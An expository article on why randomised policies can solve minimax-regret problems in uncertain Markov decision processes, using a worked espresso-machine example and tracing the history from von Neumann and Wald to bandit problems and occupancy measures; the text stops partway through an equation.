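# Randomised policies as solutions of minimax-regret problems in sequential decision-making

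## Why a known decision process needs no randomising, and an uncertain one may

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated choices whose outcomes depend partly on chance. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities that each action moves the process from one state to another, and the rewards along the way. Operations researchers began using such models around 1950 for problems such as deciding how much stock to hold, and the models have since spread to ecology, economics, telecommunications and health care.

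A planner who knows all the probabilities and rewards can always find a best plan that names one action for each state. When parts of the model are unknown, the planner may instead judge a plan by its regret, the amount by which it falls short of the best plan in hindsight, and look for the plan whose largest regret is smallest. Under this criterion, called minimax regret, a plan that picks actions at random is sometimes strictly better than every plan that does not.

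In the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) points out two drawbacks of randomised plans. They need a fresh random sample at every visit to a state, and in health care it may be hard to explain to practitioners why a random number generator makes part of the decision. These drawbacks make it useful to know when randomising is needed and why.

### States, actions and policies

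In *Discrete Dynamic Programming*, Blackwell (1962) described a model in which someone observes the state of a system each day and chooses an action from a finite list. The state and the action determine the immediate income and the probabilities of the next day's state. A unit of income n days ahead is worth γⁿ today, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1.

A café owner has one espresso machine. At the start of each season she finds it either sound or worn, and she either runs it or sends it for service. Running a sound machine earns 10 over the season, and the machine is then equally likely to be sound or worn at the next inspection. Running a worn machine earns 3 and leaves it worn. Service takes the whole season, earns nothing, and returns a sound machine. The discount factor γ is 1/2, which discounts the future steeply but keeps the arithmetic short.

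A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It is deterministic if it specifies one action at each decision, and randomised if it gives a probability to each action and draws afresh each time. It is stationary if its choice depends only on the current state, and history-dependent if its choice may also depend on what happened earlier. "Service the machine whenever it is worn" is stationary and deterministic, "service a worn machine with probability 0.3" is stationary and randomised, and "service it after two worn seasons in a row" is history-dependent. A mixture of policies instead picks one complete deterministic policy at random before the start and follows it throughout.

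The value of a policy π is the expected discounted sum of its rewards,

V(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where rₜ is the reward in period t and the expectation covers both the chance events in the process and any draws the policy makes.

### One score for each action

When the owner knows the numbers, she can work out the best value v(s) attainable from each state s. These values satisfy the Bellman equation,

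v(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) ],

in which r(s,a) is the reward for action a in state s, P(s′|s,a) is the probability of moving to s′, and the sum runs over the possible next states. The bracket is the score of an action: what it earns now, plus the discounted value of where it leads. The equation has exactly one solution, because its right-hand side shrinks errors. Two guesses at v that differ by at most d produce new guesses that differ by at most γd, so repeated substitution closes in on the same answer from any starting point.

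For the espresso machine, the solution is 16 for a sound machine and 8 for a worn one. When the machine is sound, running it scores 10 + ½(½·16 + ½·8) = 16 and servicing it scores 0 + ½·16 = 8. When it is worn, running it scores 3 + ½·8 = 7 and servicing it scores 0 + ½·16 = 8. The owner should therefore run the machine while it is sound and service it when it is worn.

If she instead randomises, running a worn machine with probability x before returning to the best policy, her expected score is 7x + 8(1 − x) = 8 − x. This is a weighted average of the two scores, so it cannot exceed the larger one.

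The same argument, applied repeatedly, covers every policy, including those that use memory and randomise. Suppose a policy has reached state s after history h and chooses action a with probability π(a|h). If the process ended at the next state s′ with a final reward of v(s′), the policy's expected discounted reward from h would be Σ π(a|h)·score(s,a). This is at most the best score in s, which is v(s). Repeating the step over H + 1 periods shows that the expected discounted reward from those periods, plus γ^(H+1) times the expected v of the state then reached, is at most v at the starting state. The last term tends to zero as H grows, so no policy has a value above v. A policy that takes a highest-scoring action in every state has value exactly v, and it needs neither memory nor randomisation.

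In an MDP with finitely many states and actions and a discounted return, there is a stationary deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state. Grand-Clément states this as the fundamental theorem of MDPs. Blackwell found a stronger form, which *Blackwell Optimality in Markov Decision Processes with Partial Observation* restates, in which a single such policy is optimal for every discount factor close enough to one.

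The planner therefore has to search only a finite list of rules instead of infinitely many, although the list can be long. Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, count 7⁹⁵ stationary deterministic policies in the smallest of their drone-navigation problems. With the Bellman equation, the planner does not have to check them one by one.

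A randomised policy can also be optimal, but it gains nothing over the best deterministic one. If a worn machine earned 4 instead of 3, running it and servicing it would both score 8, and choosing between them at random, with any probabilities, would also be optimal. The theorem's proof requires each action to have a single score in each state, and a planner who does not know the parameters has no such score.

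### Scenarios, regret and guaranteed value

*Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) defines an uncertain MDP as a finite set of MDPs, called scenarios, that share their states, actions and discount factor but may differ in rewards, transition probabilities and starting conditions. One scenario is true, but the planner does not know which.

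The set of scenarios carries no probabilities. A planner who assigned them could average each policy's value over the scenarios. Each policy would then have a single value, as in a known decision process, and the planner would not need to randomise. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) explains why a planner might not assign probabilities: several models may be plausible with no defensible distribution over them, and a good average under an arbitrary distribution can hide poor performance in a single model.

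V(π,m) is the value of policy π in scenario m, and B(m) is the highest value any policy reaches in that scenario. Two criteria for choosing a policy do not require probabilities over scenarios.

- Maximin value chooses the policy with the highest guaranteed value: max over π of min over m of V(π,m).
- Minimax regret first defines the regret of π in scenario m as B(m) − V(π,m), and then chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest: min over π of max over m of [ B(m) − V(π,m) ].

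Engelen and colleagues explain why one might prefer minimax regret to maximin value. A low guaranteed value may mean that the policy is poor, or only that one scenario is hard for every policy. Maximin value does not distinguish these cases, but minimax regret does, because it measures how far the policy falls short of the best attainable value in each scenario and then takes the largest shortfall.

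The definition can also be read as a game. For uncertain rewards, Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, describe a decision maker who picks a policy and an adversary who then chooses the reward function that maximises that policy's regret. Theorists often call this adversary nature, and the minimax theorem pairs the best policy with a least favourable prior, which is a distribution over scenarios. If the best policy's largest regret is δ, no other policy could have outperformed it by more than δ in any scenario.

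Both terms in the regret are expected values. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) describes the regret of a fixed policy as its expected suboptimality over a single episode. The benchmark policy, B(m), is chosen with knowledge of the scenario but not of how chance events within it will turn out. A café owner whose machine was sound but wore out after one season has had bad luck, but she has no regret in this sense if the best policy for her scenario would also have run the machine.

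### Two actions and two scenarios

The espresso machine has now stopped altogether. The fault is in either the pump (scenario 1) or the valve (scenario 2), and the owner has to order one of two repairs before anyone can open the machine. Repair a gives a reward of 10 in scenario 1 and a reward of 2 in scenario 2. Repair b gives rewards of 4 and 6, respectively. This is an uncertain MDP with one state and one decision, about the smallest in which randomising can help.

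The best attainable value is 10 in scenario 1 and 6 in scenario 2. Action a has regret 0 in scenario 1 and 4 in scenario 2, while action b has regret 6 in scenario 1 and 0 in scenario 2. A planner who must choose a single action picks a, because its largest regret is 4, compared with 6 for b.

If the owner instead chooses a with probability p, her expected payoff in scenario 1 is 10p + 4(1 − p), so her regret is 6(1 − p). In scenario 2, her expected payoff is 2p + 6(1 − p), so her regret is 4p. Raising p lowers her regret in scenario 1 and raises it in scenario 2, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. Setting 6(1 − p) = 4p gives p = 0.6, with a regret of 2.4 in both scenarios.

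| Choice | Value in scenario 1 | Value in scenario 2 | Lowest value | Regret in scenario 1 | Regret in scenario 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| b | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| a with probability 0.6 | 7.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| a with probability 0.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 4.8 |

Engelen and colleagues use the general form of this calculation in one of their proofs. If the largest regret of a mixture is max{(1 − x)D, xE}, with D and E positive (here 6 and 4), its minimum is DE/(D + E), at x = D/(D + E). This minimum is always below both D and E. So whenever there are only two actions and two scenarios, and each action is strictly better in a different scenario, some random choice between the actions has a smaller largest regret than either action alone.

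In a known process, the expected payoff is linear in p, so it reaches its maximum at p = 0 or p = 1. With two scenarios there are two regret lines, one falling from 6 to 0 and the other rising from 0 to 4. The planner minimises the higher of the two, which forms a V with its lowest point between 0 and 1. More generally, the maximum of any number of linear functions is convex, and a convex function can have its minimum between the ends of an interval. The averaging argument from the known process still holds within each scenario, but it fails for the largest regret because the scenario that is worst for a is not the one that is worst for b.

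The 2.4 is an average over the draw. In scenario 1, the owner's shortfall is 0 if the draw gives a and 6 if it gives b, while always choosing a keeps the shortfall to at most 4 in either scenario. Randomising here reduces the worst expected shortfall, but it does not help someone who wants to limit the worst realised shortfall.

Maximising the worst-case expected payoff, like minimising the maximum regret, can require randomising. Action a guarantees a payoff of 2 and action b guarantees 4. If a is chosen with probability p, the expected payoffs in the two scenarios are 4 + 6p and 6 − 4p. The smaller of the two is highest at p = 0.2, where both equal 5.2, which is more than either action guarantees alone. The smaller of two linear functions is concave, and its maximum can lie strictly between p = 0 and p = 1.

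The two criteria nevertheless lead to quite different choices. The maximin choice has a regret of 4.8 in scenario 1, more than action a has in either scenario, while the minimax-regret choice guarantees a payoff of only 3.6, less than action b guarantees. Suppose a pump fault came with an insurance payment that added 10 to both payoffs in scenario 1. The regrets would not change, so the minimax-regret choice would still be p = 0.6. But scenario 2 would now be the worse one for every p, so the maximin choice would be b, which guarantees 6. The maximin choice also changes if the two payoffs vary independently instead of both being determined by one unknown fact, whereas the minimax-regret choice stays the same.

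Randomising is unnecessary under uncertainty when one option is a good enough compromise. If the owner had a third repair that paid 8 and 4, its regret would be 2 in each scenario, and she should choose it outright. If it paid 7 and 3 instead, its regret would be 3 in each, and the draw between a and b would still be better. Some problems already include a good enough compromise. Engelen and colleagues describe an actuator with an unknown slip p between 0 and 1 and nine possible calibrations c, from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/8, each of which succeeds with probability 1 − (p − c)². The calibration 1/2 has a largest regret of 1/4, and any random calibration has a larger one. When the slip is 0 or 1, the expected regret of a random calibration is the squared error of the average calibration plus the variance of the draw. That squared error is at least 1/4 for one of these two slips, and the variance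 adds to it.

A mixture need not combine the actions that are best in each scenario. In an example by Brice and colleagues, an agent makes one move without knowing which of two states it starts in. Action b is best from one state and action a from the other, and choosing between them with equal probability guarantees an expected payoff of 0.5. Choosing with equal probability between two other actions, c and d, guarantees 0.75, even though neither is best from either state.

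### Several decisions

With more than one decision, the planner chooses among complete policies instead of actions. If the planner draws a deterministic policy by lottery before the start, the lottery's value in each scenario is the weighted average of the policies' values. Regret in each scenario is then linear in the weights and the largest regret is convex in them, so the V-shaped picture carries over to more dimensions. Brice and colleagues also show that, for guaranteed value over a finite horizon, a lottery over at most n deterministic policies suffices for n scenarios.

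The probabilities that a randomised policy uses in separate states multiply along a path. Grand-Clément gives a small example with no uncertainty. From the start, action 1 leads to a left-hand state and action 2 to a right-hand state. Action 1 reaches the goal from the left-hand state, and action 2 reaches it from the right-hand state. "Always 1" and "always 2" both succeed every time, and so does a policy that chooses between them once by lottery at the start. But a policy that tosses a fair coin afresh in each state fails half the time. The straight-line argument therefore applies to a single draw between policies, not to separate draws in each state.

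A policy with memory can learn the true scenario from the results of earlier decisions, which reduces the need to randomise but may not remove it. In an example from Grand-Clément, a process returns to the same state every second period. One of the two actions available there leads to a state that gives a reward of 1, and the other leads to a state that gives no reward. The two scenarios differ only in which action is the good one. The best stationary policy under maximin value takes each action with probability 1/2 at every return. A policy with memory does much better by randomising in this way only once, observing which state follows, and taking the good action from then on.

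The best attainable value is the same in both scenarios, about 4.74 with a discount factor of 0.9, so regret and guaranteed value rank the policies in the same order. A stationary deterministic policy has a largest regret of 4.74, because in one scenario it never earns any reward. The stationary coin toss reduces this to 2.37. A deterministic policy that learns from its first step has a largest regret of 0.9, the discounted reward it loses if its first guess is wrong, and tossing a coin for that step reduces this to 0.45. Memory removes most of the regret here, but it cannot help with the first decision, so randomising that decision still halves the largest regret, as it did without memory.

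Raskin and Sankur (2014), in *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes*, found something similar for a single strategy that has to reach a target in whichever of two environments turns out to be real. In some cases, a randomised strategy achieves a pair of success probabilities, one for each environment, that no deterministic strategy can match. Planners still often use only deterministic policies. Lutz and colleagues do so mainly because it leaves a finite set to search. The restriction seems to add little regret on their test problems, since small sets of deterministic policies, with the best one chosen once the scenario is known, already bring regret close to zero. Lutz and colleagues accept that randomised policies may do better on other problems.

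## Randomised choice against an unknown state of nature, 1928 to 1970

The theory of randomised choice began with parlour games. In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann studied games in which two players choose without knowing each other's choice and one player's gain is the other's loss. In matching pennies, for example, one player wins a coin if both show the same face and loses one if the faces differ. A player who always shows heads loses every round to an opponent who has noticed, while a player who tosses the coin breaks even on average against anyone. Game theorists call a fixed choice a pure strategy and a lottery over pure strategies a mixed strategy.

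Von Neumann proved the minimax theorem for two-player zero-sum games in which each player has finitely many pure strategies and may mix them, that is, choose among them at random. He showed that the highest average gain the first player can guarantee equals the lowest average gain to which the second player can limit the first. In matching pennies, both numbers are 0. Without mixing, they differ, because the first player can guarantee only a loss of 1 and the second cannot rule out paying 1.

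### Wald's game against nature

The statistician Abraham Wald applied the theorem to problems with only one real player. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) considered an experimenter who has to act without knowing which probability distribution generates the observations. In one of his examples, a manufacturer submits a lot with an unknown proportion p of defective units, and the experimenter accepts or rejects it, perhaps after inspecting a sample. The loss from accepting the lot is c₁(p − p₀) if p is above a break-even level p₀ and zero otherwise. The loss from rejecting it is c₂(p₀ − p) if p is below p₀ and zero otherwise. A correct decision always has zero loss, so the loss in this example is already a regret.

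Suppose p₀ is 0.1, c₁ and c₂ are both 100, and the experimenter inspects nothing. The largest possible loss is 90 from accepting, when every unit is defective, and 10 from rejecting, when none is. An experimenter who accepts with probability 0.1 has an expected loss of 9 in both extreme cases and less in between.

Wald defined randomised decision functions. At each stage of an experiment, such a rule assigns probabilities to the available steps, which are to observe further or to stop and take one of the final decisions. A chance mechanism then picks the step. Such a rule is very nearly a history-dependent randomised policy. Wald's first paper on the subject, in 1939, covered only non-randomised rules and single-stage experiments. He recognised the connection with game theory in 1945.

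In Wald's game, nature chooses the true distribution and the experimenter chooses the decision function. He conceded that the analogy is incomplete, because nature can hardly be said to want the experimenter's loss to be large. But he thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if it did, since the experimenter does not know nature's choice. For readers who rejected that attitude, he argued that the theory of games also helps to prove a result that does not depend on it. Under fairly general conditions, if a rule is neither optimal under some prior nor a limit of such rules, another rule does at least as well in every state and better in at least one.

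Wald noted, too, that a lottery over complete non-randomised rules is equivalent to some rule that randomises stage by stage. Grand-Clément's two-step example, in which a lottery between "always 1" and "always 2" beats fresh coin tosses, may seem to contradict him. The conflict disappears once the later probabilities may depend on the earlier actions. Suppose the lottery gives a weight to each deterministic policy, and let C(h) be the set of policies that would have taken every action recorded in the history h. The equivalent randomised policy is

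π(a|h) = (total weight of the policies in C(h) that take a after h) / (total weight of C(h)).

Along any path, the numerator at one step is the denominator at the next, so the product of the probabilities equals the total weight of the policies that follow the whole path. The path has the same probability under the lottery, apart from the chance events in the process, which are the same for both. In Grand-Clément's example, the first action is a fair draw and the second is certain, because only "always 1" leads to the left-hand state.

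*Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret* (Androulakis and Dimitrakakis, 2014) uses this equivalence for MDPs with an unknown scenario. A fixed finite horizon allows only finitely many deterministic policies, so an optimal lottery over them exists, and a randomised policy with memory achieves the same result.

### The least favourable prior

For a finite regret table, let R(i,j) be the regret of action i in scenario j. A mixture x gives probability xᵢ to action i, and a prior q gives probability qⱼ to scenario j. The minimax theorem becomes

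min over x of max over j of Σᵢ xᵢR(i,j) = max over q of min over i of Σⱼ qⱼR(i,j).

The left-hand side is the minimax regret. On the right-hand side, the planner knows the prior and takes the single action with the lowest expected regret. The least favourable prior is the one that makes this lowest regret as high as possible. Let δ be the common value of the two sides.

The optimal mixture and the least favourable prior constrain each other. Suppose that the planner draws the action from the optimal mixture and that nature independently draws the scenario from the least favourable prior. The resulting expected regret is an average, over scenarios, of the mixture's regrets. None of these exceeds δ, so the average is at most δ. It is also an average, over actions, of their expected regrets under the prior. None of these is below δ, so the average is at least δ. It must therefore equal δ exactly,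 which leaves no slack on either side:

- In every scenario to which the prior gives positive probability, the mixture has regret exactly δ.
- Every action that the mixture uses has expected regret exactly δ under the prior, the lowest that any action attains. In game theorists' terms, it is a best reply to the prior.

The café owner's two repairs show both properties. If q is the probability of a pump fault (scenario 1), repair a has expected regret 4(1 − q) and repair b has 6q. Both equal 2.4 when q = 0.4. The optimal mixture, which uses a with probability 0.6, has expected regret 2.4 in each scenario.

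A Bayesian, who minimises expected regret under a prior, would have no reason to toss a coin here. If she believes that the probability of a pump fault is 0.4, she is indifferent between a, b and any mixture of them. With any other prior she strictly prefers one repair. Yet neither repair alone is minimax, and only the requirement of low regret in both scenarios fixes the probabilities at 0.6 and 0.4.

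The least favourable prior under the maximin criterion, which makes the best expected payoff as low as possible, also gives the pump fault a probability of 0.4. Either repair then has an expected payoff of 5.2. But the maximin mixture chooses a with probability 0.2 instead of 0.6. Since the prior is the same under both criteria, the randomisation comes from the criterion and not from beliefs about the fault.

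This carries over to several decisions. Androulakis and Dimitrakakis state that for any probability distribution over MDPs, some deterministic policy with memory is optimal, since the averaging argument for a known process applies again after each history. But a minimax solution requires equal outcomes across scenarios, and there may be no deterministic policy that achieves this.

Wald used the link between priors and mixtures to check a proposed solution. The statistician guesses a prior, finds a rule that is optimal under it, and computes the rule's largest expected loss. If this equals the rule's expected loss under the prior, the rule is minimax and the prior is least favourable. For the two repairs, the prior of 0.4 proves that no scheme can guarantee the owner an expected regret below 2.4.

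Androulakis and Dimitrakakis describe a way to search for the solution by repeated play. The planner keeps a weight for each of N policies and draws one in proportion to the weights. Nature then chooses the prior that minimises the planner's expected value, and the planner raises the weight of each policy according to its value under that prior. If the values lie between −1 and 1 and the planner can compute them exactly, the total over K rounds falls short of the best fixed mixture by at most 2√(K log N), so the shortfall per round tends to zero. Subtracting each scenario's benchmark adapts this procedure to regret. They thought it achievable for small problems but saw no useful procedure for larger ones.

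The minimax theorem can fail when both players have infinitely many choices. In Wald's example, each player names a positive whole number and the larger number wins 1. However one player randomises, the other can name a number that is almost certainly larger, so neither can guarantee an expected result better than a loss of 1. Wald proved that the theorem still holds if a finite set of strategies can approximate either player's set as closely as desired. It therefore holds when there are finitely many scenarios and the values are bounded, even if there are infinitely many policies.

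### Savage on pessimism and regret

Leonard Savage, another statistician, discussed Wald's theory in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951). Lecture slides from cemmap, a research centre for econometrics, quote him calling the minimax rule "indeed ultra-pessimistic" and saying it can lead to absurd conclusions. He wrote that someone who follows the rule might act as if in complete ignorance, however much relevant experimentation had been done. He did not consider minimax regret ultra-pessimistic, because it defines loss as the shortfall from the best available decision rather than as negative income.

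Suppose the café owner has the insurance against a pump fault, so that repair a pays 20 or 2 and repair b pays 14 or 6. She can also run a free test that indicates the right fault nine times out of ten. Always choosing b guarantees 6. If she follows the test and the valve is at fault, she receives 6 nine times in ten and 2 otherwise, an average of 5.6. Under maximin value she therefore ignores this test, and would ignore any other imperfect one.

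Under minimax regret, the insurance makes no difference and the test is valuable. Following the test gives an expected regret of 0.6 if the pump is at fault and 0.4 if the valve is, compared with 2.4 in both cases without it. A little randomising lowers the maximum expected regret from 0.6 to 4/7, or about 0.57. The owner should choose a whenever the test indicates the pump, and b with probability 20/21 and a with probability 1/21 when it indicates the valve. Her expected regret is then the same whichever part is at fault.

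The least favourable prior now assigns probability 6/7 to a pump fault. If the test indicates the valve, Bayes' rule lowers that probability to 0.4, the only value at which the two repairs are equally good. If it indicates the pump, the probability rises above 0.98 and repair a is clearly better. The optimal rule therefore randomises only when the test indicates the valve.

Savage later stopped advocating the minimax rules. His 1954 book, *The Foundations of Statistics*, derived the maximisation of subjective expected utility from axioms about choice and included a chapter of objections to those rules. In the preface to the second edition, dated 1971, he listed them among the "ill-founded" devices of the statisticians who base probability on long-run frequency (Savage, 1972).

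### Axioms and the menu of options

In the early 1950s several authors tried to settle which criterion was right by listing the properties any reasonable criterion should have. The statistician Herman Chernoff drew up a list for an objective scientist facing finitely many states of nature, but found that no criterion satisfied all of it. When he dropped one property, the only criterion that satisfied the rest was to treat all states as equally likely. He held the result back for some years before publishing it in 1954, but his earlier discussion paper was already circulating. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) traces the axioms that the economist Leonid Hurwicz used in 1951 to that discussion paper.

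Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, a RAND Corporation memorandum published in 1954, compared four criteria by the conditions each satisfies. The criteria were maximin value, minimax regret, equal probabilities for all states, and Hurwicz's criterion, which scores an option by a weighted average of its best and worst payoffs. Four of his conditions distinguish the criteria.

| Criterion | A new option never changes the ranking of the old ones | A bonus paid to every option in one scenario changes nothing | Listing a scenario twice changes nothing | A coin toss between equally good options is no worse than either |
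|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximin value | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hurwicz | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Minimax regret | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) uses the name "row adjunction" for the condition about new options and "bonus invariance" for the one about bonuses, such as the insurance payment. For the listing condition, the owner can split the valve failure into two scenarios, one for each place where the valve may have failed, with the same payoffs in both. With the original two scenarios treated as equally likely, repair a has the higher average payoff, 6 against 5. With three equally likely scenarios, the averages are about 4.7 for a and 5.3 for b, so describing the same fault in more detail reverses the choice.

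Hurwicz's criterion can make a planner averse to randomising. Suppose one option yields 1 in the first scenario and 0 in the second, and another yields the reverse. With a weight of 0.8 on the best payoff, each option scores 0.8, but a fair draw between them has an expected payoff of 0.5 in both scenarios and so scores only 0.5.

Minimax regret fails only the condition about new options, which was Chernoff's objection to it. Suppose the owner hears of a third repair, c, with a payoff of 0 if the pump is at fault and 9 if the valve is. The best payoff with a valve fault rises from 6 to 9, so the regrets of a and b in that case each rise by 3.

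| Repair | Payoffs (pump, valve) | Regrets without c | Largest without c | Regrets with c | Largest with c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10, 2 | 0, 4 | 4 | 0, 7 | 7 |
| b | 4, 6 | 6, 0 | 6 | 6, 3 | 6 |
| c | 0, 9 | – | – | 10, 0 | 10 |

If the owner must choose a single repair, she picks a from the shorter list and b from the longer one. Adding c to the list reverses her choice between a and b, even though she does not choose c.

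If she may randomise, the optimal mixture changes from a and b to a and c. Choosing a with probability p and c otherwise gives regrets of 10(1 − p) and 7p, which are equal at p = 10/17, giving a minimax regret of 70/17, or about 4.12. Under the least favourable prior, the pump fault has a probability of 7/17 and b has an expected regret of 72/17. This is slightly above 70/17, so the optimal mixture does not include b.

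This mixture includes c, but a new repair can change the probabilities of a and b even when the optimal mixture leaves it out. If the third repair is instead d, which pays 0 and 7, the regrets become 0 and 5 for a, 6 and 1 for b, and 10 and 0 for d. The optimal mixture then chooses a and b with probability 1/2 each, with a regret of 3 in both scenarios. Adding d lowers the probability of a from 0.6 to 0.5, although the owner never orders d. Under maximin value, adding d would change nothing.

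Defenders of minimax regret reply that its choice is meant to depend on the menu of options. If the valve is broken, an owner who orders a gives up more when she could have ordered c. The length of the menu matters to someone who has to answer for missed opportunities. The reply is weaker where the menu is arbitrary, because whoever draws it up can shift the choice by adding an option that nobody will use.

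Milnor showed that minimax regret satisfies a weaker condition, under which a new option does not change the ranking of the old ones if its payoff never exceeds the best of theirs in any scenario. Such an option leaves the benchmarks unchanged, so the old options' regrets stay the same. Repairs c and d matter only because their payoffs exceed 6 when the valve is at fault.

The economist Jörg Stoye published axiomatic defences of minimax regret in 2011. He dropped the requirement that choices be independent of the menu and kept the independence condition of expected-utility theory. In his comparison, this independence condition separates minimax regret from maximin value. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the owner gets the repair she chose or an outside option that is the same whichever repair she chose. All the regrets halve, so her choice under minimax regret stays the same. Her choice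 under maximin value may change. If the outside option pays 20 for a pump fault and 0 for a valve fault, the repairs become worth 15 and 1 for a, and 12 and 3 for b. The valve fault is then always the worse case, so the maximin owner, who would otherwise have mixed, chooses b outright.

None of these axiom systems settles the choice of criterion in every setting. Puppe and Schlag (2006) found that Milnor's axioms single out maximin value only if the payoffs possible in different states overlap. If some states always give lower payoffs than all the others, ignoring those states is also consistent with the axioms. The results for minimax regret depend on overlap in a similar way. Nordbrock (1974), in *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion*, listed eight desirable properties that none of the common criteria has. He gave conditions on the decision problem under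 which an iterated form of minimax regret has all eight, and examples showing that the conditions are necessary for this result.

### The two-armed bandit

The statistician Herbert Robbins applied these ideas to a problem of repeated choice in 1952. A player has n pulls on two slot machines, or two arms of one machine, and wants as many successes as possible. Each pull succeeds with a fixed probability unknown to the player, p for one arm and q for the other. The player can use the results so far to choose the next arm. Regret is n times the higher success rate minus the expected number of successes. Medical trials of two treatments have the same structure.

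With one pull and success rates anywhere between 0 and 1, a player who chooses an arm without randomising has a maximum regret of 1, reached when that arm never succeeds and the other always does. A player who tosses a fair coin has an expected regret of half the difference between the rates, which is at most 1/2. A biased coin has a maximum expected regret above 1/2, reached when the arm it favours never succeeds and the other always does. The least favourable prior gives equal probability to the two cases in which one arm always succeeds and the other never does.

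The same reasoning extends to longer horizons because the arms are symmetric. Swapping the names of the arms throughout any policy gives a second policy, whose regret at rates p and q equals the first policy's regret with the rates reversed. If the player tosses a fair coin once, before the start, to choose between the two policies, the expected regret is the average of those two regrets, which cannot exceed the larger one. The toss therefore never raises the largest regret, so the player can look for a minimax policy among those that treat the arms alike. Any such policy chooses the first arm with a fair coin. Milnor's axioms include a related symmetry condition, which the economist Eric Maskin describes as making the labels of states and decisions irrelevant.

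This argument shows that some minimax policy tosses a coin, but not that every one must. With two pulls, a direct calculation shows that the toss is needed. A deterministic policy always starts with the same arm, and if that arm never succeeds while the other always does, the first pull alone gives a regret of 1. Suppose the player picks the first arm by a fair coin, stays with it after a success and switches after a failure. If the success rates differ by d, the probability of pulling the worse arm is 1/2 on the first pull and (1 − d)/2 on the second. The expected regret is therefore d(1 − d/2), which reaches its maximum of 1/2 at d = 1. No policy can do better, because under the least favourable prior for one pull, the first pull alone gives an expected regret of at least 1/2. Randomising again halves the largest regret, and under the randomised policy the second pull does not increase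 the worst-case regret.

Robbins studied the same rule, staying after a success and switching after a failure, over many pulls. If p > q, the long-run share of pulls on the worse arm is (1 − p)/(2 − p − q), so the loss per pull is (p − q)(1 − p)/(2 − p − q). This is at most 3 − 2√2, or about 0.17, whereas tossing a fair coin before every pull can lose as much as 1/2 per pull. But a constant loss per pull means total regret grows in proportion to n. Robbins also gave a rule whose average loss per pull tends to zero. The player mostly uses the arm that has done better so far, but returns to each arm at prearranged times that become increasingly rare.

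In 1970, Johannes Fabius and Willem van Zwet included randomisation in their definition of a strategy, which specifies the probability of choosing the first arm next for each record of past choices and results. They studied which strategies are optimal under some prior and which are minimax. Each further pull multiplies the number of possible records, so minimax strategies could be worked out explicitly for only a few pulls.

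For long horizons, the statistician Walter Vogel had shown in 1960 that the minimax regret grows in proportion to √n. Regret cannot grow more slowly because two arms whose success rates differ by about 1/√n are hard to tell apart in n pulls, and pulling the worse one a fixed share of the time produces regret of order √n. Vogel analysed a simple design that attains this growth rate, in which the player pulls both arms once in each round until one leads by m successes, and then pulls only that arm.

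If the rates differ by d, each round adds d to the expected regret and d to the better arm's expected lead. That lead never exceeds m, so the expected regret from the rounds is at most m. The probability that the worse arm reaches the required lead first is at most e^(−2md). Staying with the worse arm adds at most nd to the regret, so the expected regret from this error is at most nd·e^(−2md), which is no more than n/(2em) for any d. The design's total expected regret is therefore at most m + n/(2em). This bound is smallest when m is about 0.43√n, where it is about 0.86√n, or about 86 for 10,000 pulls.

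This design does not require randomisation. It pulls each arm equally often before committing to one, so its regret is the same whichever arm is better. Randomising halves the maximum regret when there are only one or two pulls, but over a long horizon it can improve on a deterministic policy of this kind by at most a constant factor.

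## Known dynamics and uncertain rewards, 1953 to 2011

Wald's method replaces a lottery over complete policies with a draw at each decision, but the planner must remember every earlier action. In 1953 the mathematician Harold Kuhn proved a general version of this result for games with several moves. Players with perfect recall never forget their own earlier moves or what they knew when they made them. Kuhn showed that they can replace any lottery over complete strategies with separate draws at each decision without changing the probability of any outcome, whatever the other players do.

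A player who forgets earlier choices can do worse by replacing a lottery over whole plans with a separate random draw at each decision. Suppose an opponent secretly picks left or right, and the player wins by naming that side twice but cannot remember the first answer when giving the second. A fair lottery between "left twice" and "right twice" wins half the time. Two separate fair draws win a quarter of the time, and no other probabilities for separate draws guarantee more.

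A stationary policy chooses actions using only the current state. When the planner knows the transition probabilities and only the rewards are uncertain, the planner loses nothing by ignoring earlier states and actions. For any lottery over policies, some stationary randomised policy has the same expected value under every possible reward function. Standard software can therefore solve the minimax-regret problem for a list of reward scenarios.

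### Counting visits

The proof uses the occupancy measure, which is the expected discounted number of times a policy takes each action in each state:

f(s,a) = Σ γᵗ · Pr(state s and action a in period t), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

Suppose the café owner's espresso machine starts sound and the discount factor is 1/2, as before. If she services the machine whenever it is worn, the discounted count is 1.6 for running a sound machine and 0.4 for servicing a worn one. The counts add up to 2 because 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. Running a sound machine earns 10 and a service earns nothing, so the policy's value is 10 × 1.6 = 16, the same as the value from the Bellman equation.

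In general, the value of a policy is

V = Σ r(s,a) f(s,a),

summed over all states and actions. This is linear in f. It is usually not linear in the policy's action probabilities, because those multiply along each path.

The counts have to balance. For every state s′,

Σ f(s′,a) = p₀(s′) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) f(s,a),

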